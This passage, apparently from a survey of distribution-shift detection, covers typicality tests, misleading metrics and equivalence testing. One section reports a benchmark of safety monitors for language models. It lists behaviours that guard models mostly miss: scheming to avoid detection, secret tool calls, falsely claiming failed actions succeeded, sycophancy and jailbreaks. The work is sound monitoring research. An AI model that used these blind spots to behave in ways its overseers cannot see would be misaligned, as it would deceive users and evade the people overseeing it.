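The first impossibility theorems of this kind appeared in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats the general result as established. The remaining disagreement is about how much the result matters in practice.

### What a known gap can guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection is often learnable under a weaker definition. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, which means that for a given accuracy, one sample size must be enough for every pair of P and Q under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm must still reach any desired accuracy, but the amount of reference data it needs can depend on P.

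Even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when P and Q do not overlap. If half of the deployment inputs come from Q, no algorithm can keep its expected error below 25% for every non-overlapping pair. But detection becomes non-uniformly learnable if P and Q are separated by more than a known distance τ. The detector accepts any input within τ of a reference input and flags everything else. Inputs from Q cannot be that close, so it never misses one. Its only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the reference data cover more of P. Detection is also learnable for non-overlapping P and Q if there are known limits on how abruptly the density of P or Q can change.

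This detector reverses the usual guarantee. The gap rules out missed shifts, but the false alarm rate depends on the amount of data. Suppose P consists of equally likely, tight clusters that are far apart. With 10,000 clusters and 10,000 reference inputs, the detector flags 37% of ordinary inputs because they come from clusters missing from the reference data. With a million clusters and the same number of reference inputs, it flags 99%. Uniform learnability fails because P could have any number of clusters, so no sample size keeps false alarms low for every P.

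Garov and Chaudhuri recover uniform learnability by assuming a known limit on the diameter of the region P occupies. The required sample can still be very large, because a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ can hold ten billion points that are all more than τ from each other.

Non-uniform learnability is still useful, because developers can measure false alarms on held-out reference data and keep collecting data until the rate is acceptable. But they cannot measure τ this way, because it depends on Q. If shifted inputs come closer to P than the developers assumed, the detector may accept them, and the developers cannot discover the mistake from the reference data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties such as a gap. This is plausible for benchmarks that compare animals with house numbers, but a deployed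 model may encounter much subtler shifts.

### The typicality test

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) presents a test that works well on some shifts and fails completely on others. The test uses a generative model, which learns to assign a density p(x) to every possible image x. Flagging only images with low density can miss shifted data, because a model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gives higher densities to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, than to its own training images.

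Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of high dimensions. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent standard normal variables, the density would be highest at the origin, but almost every sample would lie about √3,072, or 55, units away from it. An image at the origin would therefore be very unusual despite its high density. The typical set contains the inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average under the model, a quantity called the entropy, H. For a batch of M images, the test computes

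T = |average of −log p(x) over the batch − H|

and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H from the training images. To set the threshold, they drew 50 random batches from 5,000 held-out images and took the 99th percentile of T, for a nominal false alarm rate of 1%. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten.

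Given a large enough batch, the typicality test provably detects a shift unless the typical set of the shifted data lies inside the model's. As the batch grows, the average of −log p(x) approaches its expected value under Q. If that value equals H, T approaches zero, as it does for unshifted data. The typicality test is therefore a test of means applied to log densities, and like the t-test, it can miss a shift that leaves the mean unchanged.

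This happened in several of their experiments. One model, trained on the clothing images of FashionMNIST, gave the letters of notMNIST almost the same distribution of densities as the clothing. The test flagged 1% of the letter batches at a batch size of 25, compared with 5% of ordinary clothing batches. Yet it flagged every batch of ten handwritten digits from MNIST. MMD, using features from the same model, flagged every batch of ten letters but only 27% of the digit batches. With a model trained on celebrity faces, T was smaller for CIFAR photographs than for held-out faces, so any threshold low enough to flag the photographs would have flagged the faces too.

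When the model had learned from CIFAR-10, the test also flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100, which has more classes. Nalisnick and colleagues say this is unsurprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. But their exception requires the opposite inclusion, with the shifted data, here CIFAR-100, lying inside the model's typical set. Similar average log densities would be enough to explain the result.

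Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) construct a more extreme failure in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. A typicality test transforms an ordinary input into a sequence of independent values and checks that the average square is close to 1. Their outliers repeat two numbers throughout the sequence whose squares add up to 2, so the average square is exactly 1 and the test can't detect them. A test for correlation between values two positions apart detects them every time.

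On real images, which test did better depended on the shifted data. Wang and colleagues compared their correlation test with a typicality-style test on single images, using one of their models and CIFAR-10 as the reference data. They measured how often each test ranked a random shifted image as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%. For celebrity faces, the correlation test scored 64% and the typicality-style test 47%. For house numbers, the scores were 67% and 81%.

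Zhang and colleagues dispute the idea behind typicality. They think it's more likely that the models' densities are wrong, since even an infinite sample from CIFAR-10's distribution should contain no house numbers. The error could be tiny. Suppose P is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 0.01% of the probability to 100 shifted images. The model would still generate ordinary images 99.99% of the time, but every shifted image would have a higher probability than any ordinary one. On this view, the typicality test works when it happens to compensate for the model's errors.

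They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice of acceptance region. In a long series of coin flips with a 75% chance of heads, the single most likely sequence is all heads, yet it lies outside the typical set. Replacing one sequence in the set that has exactly 75% heads with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. P alone does not determine which of the two sequences a detector should reject.

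Nalisnick and colleagues write that a reversed null would be proper for safety-critical applications. They did not use one because they assumed access only to the training dataset.

### Alarms over trivial differences

Large samples create the opposite problem, which is that the test raises alarms for tiny shifts. The no-change null is that P and Q are exactly equal, which is rarely true of data collected at different times. Suppose one input to a medical model is the patient's height, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the mean rises by 1 mm. The two cumulative distributions then differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each window, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test requires an observed gap of about 6 points, so it raises an alarm only slightly more often than it would with no shift. With a million in each window, the required gap is 0.19 points,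 and the test raises an alarm more than 99% of the time.

Janssen proves a general version of this result. At a fixed level, the power of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test approaches 1 even if the difference shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, provided that it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. A stricter level only means that the test needs more data to reject. Reducing the level from 5% to one in a million roughly doubles the gap required for rejection, which about four times as much data offsets.

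Like the alarm over the slant of MNIST's sixes, these alarms reflect a real difference that may not matter in practice. One remedy is to estimate the size of the difference and compare it with a margin. In *The limit distribution of weighted L2-goodness-of-fit statistics under fixed alternatives, with applications*, Baringhaus, Ebner and Henze (2016) derive an equivalence test and confidence intervals for the distance from the null.

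A test can miss a large shift if its distance doesn't measure the property that changed. With a million inputs, the t-test almost always raises an alarm when the mean moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation. But if the standard deviation increases tenfold and the mean stays the same, it raises an alarm only 5% of the time. Allowing the mean to move within a set margin would prevent the first alarm, but it wouldn't make the change in standard deviation any easier to detect.

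## How much shift detectors miss at a fixed false-alarm rate

No detector is guaranteed to catch every shift, so researchers measure how often a given detector misses specific shifts. They run it on a dataset it should accept, such as CIFAR-10's photographs, and on one it should flag, such as SVHN's house numbers, then count the false alarms and missed shifts. The published figures are easy to misread because papers use the same name for two different error rates.

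### The two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual definition, in which "positive" means in-distribution. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and FPR95 is the share of outliers it also accepts. FPR95 is therefore the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

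*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class instead. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of outliers, and its FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs that raise a false alarm at that threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the reference data, it reports an FPR95 of 34.9% for a detector that uses the classifier's highest softmax probability, which means that the detector flags about a third of ordinary images and misses 5% of outliers. Under the usual definition, the same figure would mean that it flags 5% of ordinary images and misses about a third of outliers.

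A hypothetical example shows how far the two readings can differ. Two detectors each score 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 outliers, and a higher score means a more unusual image.

| Score | Detector A: ordinary | Detector A: outliers | Detector B: ordinary | Detector B: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| Middle | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| High | 50 | 900 | 50 | 500 |

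To accept 95% of ordinary images, both detectors flag only the high scores. A misses 100 outliers and B misses 500, so the usual FPR95 is 10% for A and 50% for B. To catch 95% of outliers, both must flag the middle scores too. A then raises 500 false alarms and B raises 100, so the other FPR95 is 50% for A and 10% for B. If one paper reported the usual FPR95 for A and another reported the other FPR95 for B, both figures would be 10% and the detectors would look equally good.

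Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both definitions in the literature, along with papers that did not state which class was positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports that papers cite one another while switching between the two without explanation. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted but calls it a measure of "false alarms".

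### What AUROC hides

Most papers mainly report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random outlier gets a more unusual score than a random ordinary input, so guessing gives 50%. The AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive. But it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, such as one that flags half of ordinary inputs.

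Detectors A and B have the same AUROC, 92.6%, if ordinary images and outliers are randomly mixed within each row of the table. But at a 5% false alarm rate, B misses five times as many outliers as A.

Real detectors show the same problem. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, the detector that the 2017 paper introduced, with CIFAR-10 as the reference data. ODIN's AUROC against SVHN, a set of house-number images, was 89.9%, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it missed 50.9% of those images. At the same threshold, it missed 4.3% of images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and 11.4% from LSUN, a set of scenes.

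Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose a more lenient threshold by balancing misses against false alarms on CIFAR-100. This threshold reduced the misses on SVHN to 17.0% but raised the false alarm rate to 19.6%. Benchmarks often choose a separate threshold for each outlier dataset, but a deployed detector needs one threshold for all inputs.

Detectors for text can also have a high AUROC and still miss many outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026) presents a detector for language models that summarise documents. On one set of outliers, the detector had an AUROC of 93.5% and an FPR95 of 29.6%, which on the usual definition of FPR95 means that it missed almost three in ten of them.

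### Unseen failures in language models

Some developers monitor language models with a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise unsafe conversations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models catch kinds of failure that were missing from their training data. Existing guard models were trained on so many examples that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted dataset and tested them on the kinds of failure they had left out.

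The restricted dataset contains 85,164 conversations. To build it, Feng and colleagues took prompts from an existing collection, had one language model write responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another grade the harm. The benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests seven kinds of failure outside this dataset.

They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that two monitors caught at these thresholds, using guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters.

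| Test conversations | What the assistant does | Guard model alone | With two outlier detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | Responds harmfully, as in the training data | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | Tries to direct the user's actions | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmful requests in disguise, such as in code | 46.3% | 70.0% |
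| Scheming | Plans harm while trying to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly uses a tool, such as email | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or impossible action succeeded | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with the detectors added, but these include the familiar unsafe conversations. Across the seven unseen failures, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. These averages also depend heavily on which failures the benchmark includes, because the guard model caught most of the controlling conversations and almost none of the last three kinds.

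A language model checked whether the training data contained any of the seven failures. It found the most matches, 7.8%, for controlling behaviour, the failure that the guard model caught most often. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to the checker's mistakes.

The first outlier detector measures Mahalanobis distance. It fits a multivariate normal distribution to the guard model's internal activations on safe training conversations, then measures how far a new conversation lies from the centre, relative to the spread in that direction. The second uses perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the new one poorly. Feng and colleagues added a weighted outlier score to the guard model's score, choosing the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They then reset the threshold to keep the 1% limit,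 so the extra detections did not add false alarms on familiar safe conversations.

Perplexity helped with sycophancy, where the flattery makes many words hard to predict. It helped little with false claims about tools, because the score averages over the whole conversation and a short lie barely changes it. Adding the Mahalanobis detector without perplexity worked better on those cases, but it still caught only 8.5% of hidden tool calls and 1.8% of insecure code.

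Allowing more false alarms helped almost as much as adding the detectors. Raising the limit from 1% to 2% increased the guard model's published average from 38.8% to 44.1%, close to the 45.7% that the combined monitor achieved at 1%. Larger guard models did not reliably close the gap. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors caught 29.9% of unseen failures, slightly more than the 28.5% caught by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family without them. But adding both detectors to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved it by only 0.4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

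More varied training data made a bigger difference. When the nine-billion-parameter guard model also trained on six of the seven failures, it caught an average of 51.8% of cases of the seventh, up from 31.3%. Some of this improvement came from similarities between the failures, because training on one kind of deception about tools helped the model detect the other. Detection of scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but detection of insecure code reached only 1.9%.

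### What the 1% limit covers

The 1% limit applies only to safe conversations like those used to set the threshold. It does not limit how many unseen failures the monitor misses, or how often the monitor flags harmless conversations of an unfamiliar kind.

To measure the second problem, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but combined with both outlier detectors it flagged 97.8%. Most of these flags came from the Mahalanobis detector. The guard model flagged 98.4% when combined with only that detector, and 10.9% when combined with only perplexity.

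The Mahalanobis detector flagged almost all of the Swahili conversations. These flags were correct as detections of distribution shift, because the training data contained almost no Swahili, but they were false alarms for a safety monitor, because the conversations were safe. The guard model flagged 0% of them. Since MOOD has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, this result doesn't show whether the guard model correctly classified these conversations as safe or rarely flags anything in Swahili.

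Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut the share of such conversations it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no change in the average detection rate. That is still more than seven times the nominal limit. Operators also have to find each new kind of harmless input and check it before they can add examples, and the Swahili examples may not help with the next unfamiliar language.

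MOOD's miss rates come from guard models with deliberately narrow training. Commercial systems were probably trained on several of these failures, so the rates are not estimates for them. The rates are better evidence about failures that nobody has anticipated, because even commercial systems have no training examples of those.

### Earlier tests on images

Image detectors had already shown the same weakness. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) criticised evaluations that use only two datasets, one of ordinary images and one of outliers, because a detector can learn to separate those two without learning to recognise other outliers. Their alternative, OD-test, tunes the detector on one set of outliers and tests it on another.

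They tested each method on 308 combinations of datasets. A standard binary classifier separated the two datasets it had trained on almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. ODIN was the best method on the larger and more complex images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%.

Accuracy combines false alarms and misses, so these figures do not give the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers, an accuracy of 68% could mean a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 59%, or 32% for both.

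OD-test judges images one at a time. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often tests on whole batches detected a shift at a 5% level. These are the detection rates for their best method, the separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on class probabilities:

| Strength of shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
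| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The small shifts included faint noise, slight rotations and the removal of some images from one class. Even with 10,000 images, the tests missed 46% of these shifts. They detected the faintest noise in only 10% of runs, twice the allowed false-alarm rate of 5%. The 10% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from 3 detections in 30 runs.

The tests also missed more shifts when a smaller share of the images was affected. With 1,000 images, they detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors that check inputs one at a time might work better when few images are affected.

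### Recent results on images

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) presents a detector with a provable limit on false alarms. A generative model converts each image into a list of numbers that should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution if the image comes from P. The detector checks the distribution of the numbers and whether they are correlated, and uses ordinary images to set the threshold.

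With CIFAR-10 as the reference data, the detector's AUROC was 94.6% against house numbers but only 67.1% against celebrity faces. A single-image version of the typicality test scored lower on both, at 79.0% and 42.1%.

An AUROC limits the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate but does not determine it. A more lenient threshold never lowers the detection rate, so an AUROC of 67.1% allows a detection rate of at most 0.671/0.95, or 71%. The actual detection rate is probably much lower. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the detector would miss about 85% of the faces and about a quarter of the house numbers.

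Small choices in preparing a benchmark can greatly change the result. Bomatter and colleagues describe an earlier detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against the same faces was 99.9% when its developers enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones, but 50.2% when they shrank the larger images instead. Enlarging an image blurs it, so the first result may show only that the detector could recognise blur.

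Miss rates are also high for detectors that use a classifier's outputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks trained to sort ImageNet-1K photographs into 1,000 classes. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the detectors missed more than 60% of outliers on average.

Miss rates were even higher in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its original dataset. Detectors that used the model's outputs missed more than 95% of inputs from a second dataset and more than 92% from a third. Random alarms at the same false-alarm rate would miss 95%.

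### Whether classifiers can detect outliers

Li and colleagues argue that these failures occur because classifiers are trained to tell known classes apart rather than to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Training a network to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may confidently classify it as a truck.

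Detectors that use output probabilities measure how uncertain the network's classification is. This uncertainty can be high for an ordinary photograph that contains objects from several classes and low for an outlier. Detectors that use internal features measure how far those features are from the ones seen in training, but the network may represent an outlier and an ordinary image in almost the same way. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for dogs was 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

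They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary images and outliers to separate errors caused by information missing from the features from errors caused by a detector using the features poorly. This "oracle" learns from outliers, which a real detector doesn't have during training. They treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible, and attribute a real detector's additional error to its failure to use the available information.

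Even for the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on one difficult set of outliers. Much of the gap between the oracle and real detectors came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by an average of more than 10 points. But choosing those features required outliers, and the best choice for one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

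A detector that combines information from several layers could in principle do better than the oracle, which is linear and uses only the network's final features. The experiments are stronger evidence that common detectors fail on these datasets than that no detector using a classifier could succeed.

Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies. Giving the classifier an extra class for outliers worked only when the outliers in training resembled those in the test, much as OD-test had found. Hendrycks and colleagues' outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain on a separate collection of outliers. It improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the classifier should still have classified correctly.

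Some apparent misses come from faults in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark had placed one of the classifier's own training classes among the outliers. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, so it usually ranked the supposed outliers as more ordinary than the reference images. Removing the misplaced class raised the AUROC to 91.1%. The paper presents this finding as complementing Li and colleagues' argument and reports a similar gap between detectors and an oracle on a different set of benchmarks.

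## Tests that assume the data have shifted

The detectors with these high miss rates limit only false alarms. Reversing the null, as in the classifier example, limits false certificates instead. Reversing it is harder for a whole distribution than for an error rate, because Q can differ from P in many ways.

### Why the null needs a margin

No useful test exists for the reversed null that Q differs from P in any way at all. Suppose a test certifies batches of 1,000 inputs as unchanged, with a 5% limit on false certificates. Let Q be the same as P except that one input in a billion comes from somewhere else. Because Q differs from P, the test can certify at most 5% of batches from Q. But only about one batch in a million from Q contains a foreign input, and the rest are indistinguishable from batches drawn from P. The test can therefore certify at most 5.0001% of batches from P. Making the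 foreign inputs rarer brings this figure as close to 5% as we like, so the test does no better than one that ignores the data and certifies 5% of batches at random.

In symbols, let c(Q) be the probability that the test certifies a batch of n inputs from Q. For every Q in the null,

c(P) ≤ c(Q) + n × TV(P, Q) ≤ alpha + n × TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance. Since TV(P, Q) can be arbitrarily small, c(P) is at most alpha. Collecting more data does not help, because for any n there are distributions in the null that are closer still.

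In *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, Bertanha and Moreira (2016) trace results of this kind back to the 1950s and restate a theorem by Kraft. It says that a test can have power above its level against every alternative only if the null and the alternative are separated by a positive total variation distance. Mixtures of distributions from each side must be separated too. The no-change null also violates this condition, but the only consequence is that tests miss very small shifts. Under the reversed null, P is the only alternative, so the test has no power above its level.

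The workable null hypothesis is D(Q, P) ≥ θ, where D measures the distance between distributions and θ is the margin. Distributions that differ from P by less than θ now belong to the alternative, so certifying them is not an error.

With some distances, a margin is not enough to give the test useful power. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes densities on the interval from 0 to 1 of the form 1 + sin(2πjx), which are flat apart from j regular ripples. Each has a total variation distance of 0.32 from the flat density, so a margin of 0.3 puts all of them in the null. But at any sample size, the test certifies flat data and data with sufficiently fine ripples almost equally often. Because a test at the 5% level can certify the rippled data at most 5% of the time, it can certify flat data at most 5% of the time too.

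For continuous data, *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole et al., 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that large differences between the densities are smooth, which rules out fine ripples. Another solution is to choose a distance that shrinks as the ripples get finer, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel. Very fine ripples then fall within the margin, so it is not an error for the test to certify them.

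### Two one-sided tests

When only one number matters, such as the mean of a feature, the simplest equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Schuirmann analysed in 1987 for comparing drug formulations. The null is that the mean has either fallen or risen by at least θ. The procedure tests each possibility at the 5% level and certifies the mean only if it rejects both. It needs no correction for multiple testing, because a false certificate requires rejecting whichever possibility is true, which happens at most 5% of the time.

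Campbell and Gustafson give the equivalent rule for confidence intervals, which is to certify only if a 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −θ and θ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in its own tail.

In the example of patients' heights, suppose the standard deviation is 10 cm, the reference mean is known and the margin is 1 cm. With 1,000 patients, the 90% interval extends 0.52 cm on either side of the observed mean. The test therefore certifies that the shift is less than 1 cm if the observed mean is within 0.48 cm of the reference mean, which happens 87% of the time if nothing has changed. With 250 patients, the interval extends 1.04 cm on either side, so it can never fit within the margin.

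*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) notes that researchers often find the procedure's power low. With 250 patients, a single test could do somewhat better by certifying the population whenever its observed mean is within about 0.14 cm of the reference mean. A population whose mean had moved by exactly 1 cm would pass 5% of the time, and an unchanged one 17% of the time.

These calculations assume that heights are normally distributed. Without some limit on extreme values, no test can show that a mean has stayed within a given margin. If one record in a billion contained a large enough error, the mean could move by any amount while almost every batch looked unchanged. Bertanha and Moreira credit this result to Bahadur and Savage (1956). Features with a limited range, such as a classifier's output probabilities, avoid the problem.

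The certificate also covers only the mean, not the spread or any other feature of the distribution.

### Kernel tests of equivalence

Liu and Gandy developed equivalence tests for whole distributions. They use MMD if P is available only as a sample, which is the usual situation in monitoring. If P has a known density, they use the kernel Stein discrepancy, a related distance that requires only the gradient of the log density and so works even when the normalising constant is too hard to compute.

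Let Qₙ be the sample of n deployment inputs and Pₘ the sample of m reference inputs. The MMD test certifies the data if

θ − MMD(Qₙ, Pₘ) > η,

which means that the observed distance must be below the margin by more than a critical value, η. Choosing η is the difficult part. An ordinary MMD test can shuffle the two windows to imitate its null, because the null says that P and Q are equal. The reversed null contains countless distributions, and the test must limit false certificates for all of them.

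MMD satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from Q to P directly is never longer than going through the two samples:

MMD(Q, P) ≤ MMD(Q, Qₙ) + MMD(Qₙ, Pₘ) + MMD(Pₘ, P).

If the reversed null is true, the left-hand side is at least θ, and therefore

θ − MMD(Qₙ, Pₘ) ≤ MMD(Q, Qₙ) + MMD(Pₘ, P).

The right-hand side is the combined sampling error, the distance of each sample from its own distribution. Liu and Gandy set η to the 95th percentile of this error, so a false certificate can occur only when the error exceeds η, which happens 5% of the time. The argument holds for every Q in the null, so there is no need to find the worst-case Q.

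Q and P are unknown, so Liu and Gandy estimate the sampling error by bootstrapping. They draw n inputs with replacement from the deployment sample and measure the MMD between this resample and the original sample. They do the same with the reference sample, add the two distances, and repeat this many times to find the 95th percentile of the sum. They prove that the limit on false certificates holds for any fixed Q in the null as the samples grow, but not that any one sample size is large enough for every Q.

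### Why the normal version fails at small margins

An earlier method, which Liu and Gandy extended to samples of unequal size, uses a normal approximation instead. It subtracts θ² from the observed squared MMD, divides by an estimated standard error, and certifies the data if the result is below −1.645. The squared MMD is approximately normal in large samples when Q differs from P, but when they are equal the normal term vanishes and leaves a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. If the margin is small, the null includes distributions close to P, for which the normal approximation is poor. The estimated standard error can also be too small.

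In the heights example, if the kernel is the product of two heights, each measured from the reference mean, MMD is the absolute difference between the means. With 250 patients and a margin of 1 cm, the normal version certifies a population whose mean has moved by exactly 1 cm about 16% of the time, more than three times the nominal 5%. This happens because the estimated standard error of the squared difference is proportional to the observed difference. When the observed difference is small by chance, the standard error is small too, so the sample looks like strong evidence that the shift is within the margin. The error rate approaches 5% as data accumulate, but it is still about 6.5% with 10,000 patients.

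The bootstrap version avoids this problem but has less power. It relies on the triangle inequality, which allows for the errors in both samples making the distributions look closer than they are, although in practice the errors often partly cancel. When both means are unknown, each window has 2,000 patients and nothing has changed, two one-sided tests certify the mean 87% of the time, compared with 65% for the bootstrap test with the product kernel.

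Liu and Gandy compared the two versions in simulations at a 5% level, with 100 repetitions of each. In the first experiment, Q was a standard normal distribution and P was the same distribution with a different mean. They set the margin to the Stein discrepancy corresponding to a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. When the true difference was exactly at the margin, only the normal version issued too many false certificates. They then fixed the sample size at 200 and tried margins corresponding to differences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The normal version had more power at every margin, but its excess of false certificates was worst at small margins.

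The second experiment used 500 samples from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that defines a probability distribution, here over 50 variables. Liu and Gandy chose the margin so that the bootstrap test should certify unchanged data 80% of the time. The bootstrap test certified it slightly more often than that, and the normal version certified it every time. Both kept false certificates within the limit, so the normal version was better in this case.

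In the third, the reference data were images of handwritten 1s from MNIST, and the deployment data were a mixture of 1s and 3s. The normal version again issued too many false certificates. The bootstrap version stayed within the limit and certified the data almost every time when the deployment data contained no 3s. However, 100 repetitions are too few to measure an error rate precisely. If a test issued 5 false certificates in 100 runs, its true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

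### Nulls that tolerate a small shift

A robust test also uses a margin, but its null is that D(Q, P) ≤ θ, so rejecting the null means raising an alarm about a shift larger than θ. This avoids alarms over trivial differences, such as a 1 mm increase in average height. But the null is still that the data are acceptable, so the lack of an alarm doesn't establish that they are.

Liu and Gandy point out that with the Stein discrepancy, their equivalence test can use the same critical value, γ, as an existing robust test. Running both tests gives an alarm if the observed distance is above θ + γ, a certificate if it is below θ − γ, and no decision if it is in between. For the heights of 1,000 patients, with a known reference mean and a margin θ of 1 cm, γ is 0.62 cm. A difference above 1.62 cm then leads to an alarm, and one below 0.38 cm leads to a certificate. With 100,000 patients, the undecided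 range shrinks to 0.94–1.06 cm.

Kania and colleagues study robust tests, which they call tolerant tests, partly because of a problem in particle physics. Physicists look for new particles by testing whether collision data match the predictions of the Standard Model. The predictions come from imperfect simulations, so a small mismatch could come from the simulation rather than from new physics. Kania and colleagues suggest reporting the largest margin at which the test still rejects. Under mild assumptions, this is a lower confidence bound on the distance between the data's distribution and the simulated one. In monitoring, operators could use the same figure as a lower confidence bound on the size of a shift.

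They also prove that equivalence tests and tolerant tests need the same separation between "close" and "far", up to constant factors. One kind of test turns into the other if we swap its two answers and its two error limits. Reversing the null therefore doesn't in itself require much more data, but giving reliable answers about both small and large shifts does.

### How much data a certificate needs

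Suppose the data fall into k categories, such as diagnosis codes, and D is the total variation distance. The certificate that needs the fewest samples is one that the test is required to issue only when Q equals P exactly, and must refuse when Q is at least a fixed distance from P. An ordinary test of whether Q equals P must distinguish the same two cases. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the required sample size as order √k when P is known. With a million categories, √k is 1,000, so most categories never appear in the sample.

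To see how so few observations can be enough, suppose that P gives every category the same probability. Any departure from P makes two observations more likely to fall in the same category, so the test can count the pairs that do.

But a count of coincidences does not reveal how large the shift is. With a million categories, consider two shifts:

- Half of the categories become 50% more likely and the other half 50% less likely. The total variation distance is 25%.
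- A single category gains 0.05% of the total probability, taken evenly from all categories. The total variation distance is 0.05%.

Both shifts make coincidences 25% more frequent, so counting coincidences cannot distinguish them. Operators would probably want a certificate only after the second. Looking at the most common category would separate these two shifts, but other pairs are much harder to tell apart.

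The general solution is to estimate the distance itself. Valiant and Valiant (2015), in *Estimating the Unseen*, show that this takes on the order of k/log k observations and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Canonne and colleagues report that distinguishing distributions within half the margin from those beyond it requires the same order of observations. With a million categories, k/log k is about 72,000, compared with 1,000 for √k. These figures omit constant factors, so they show how the requirement grows rather than how much data to collect.

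Canonne and colleagues also cover the cases in between. Suppose the test must certify any Q within distance a of P and refuse any Q at distance b or more. The required sample size is of order

√k/b² + k × max{a/b², (a/b²)²},

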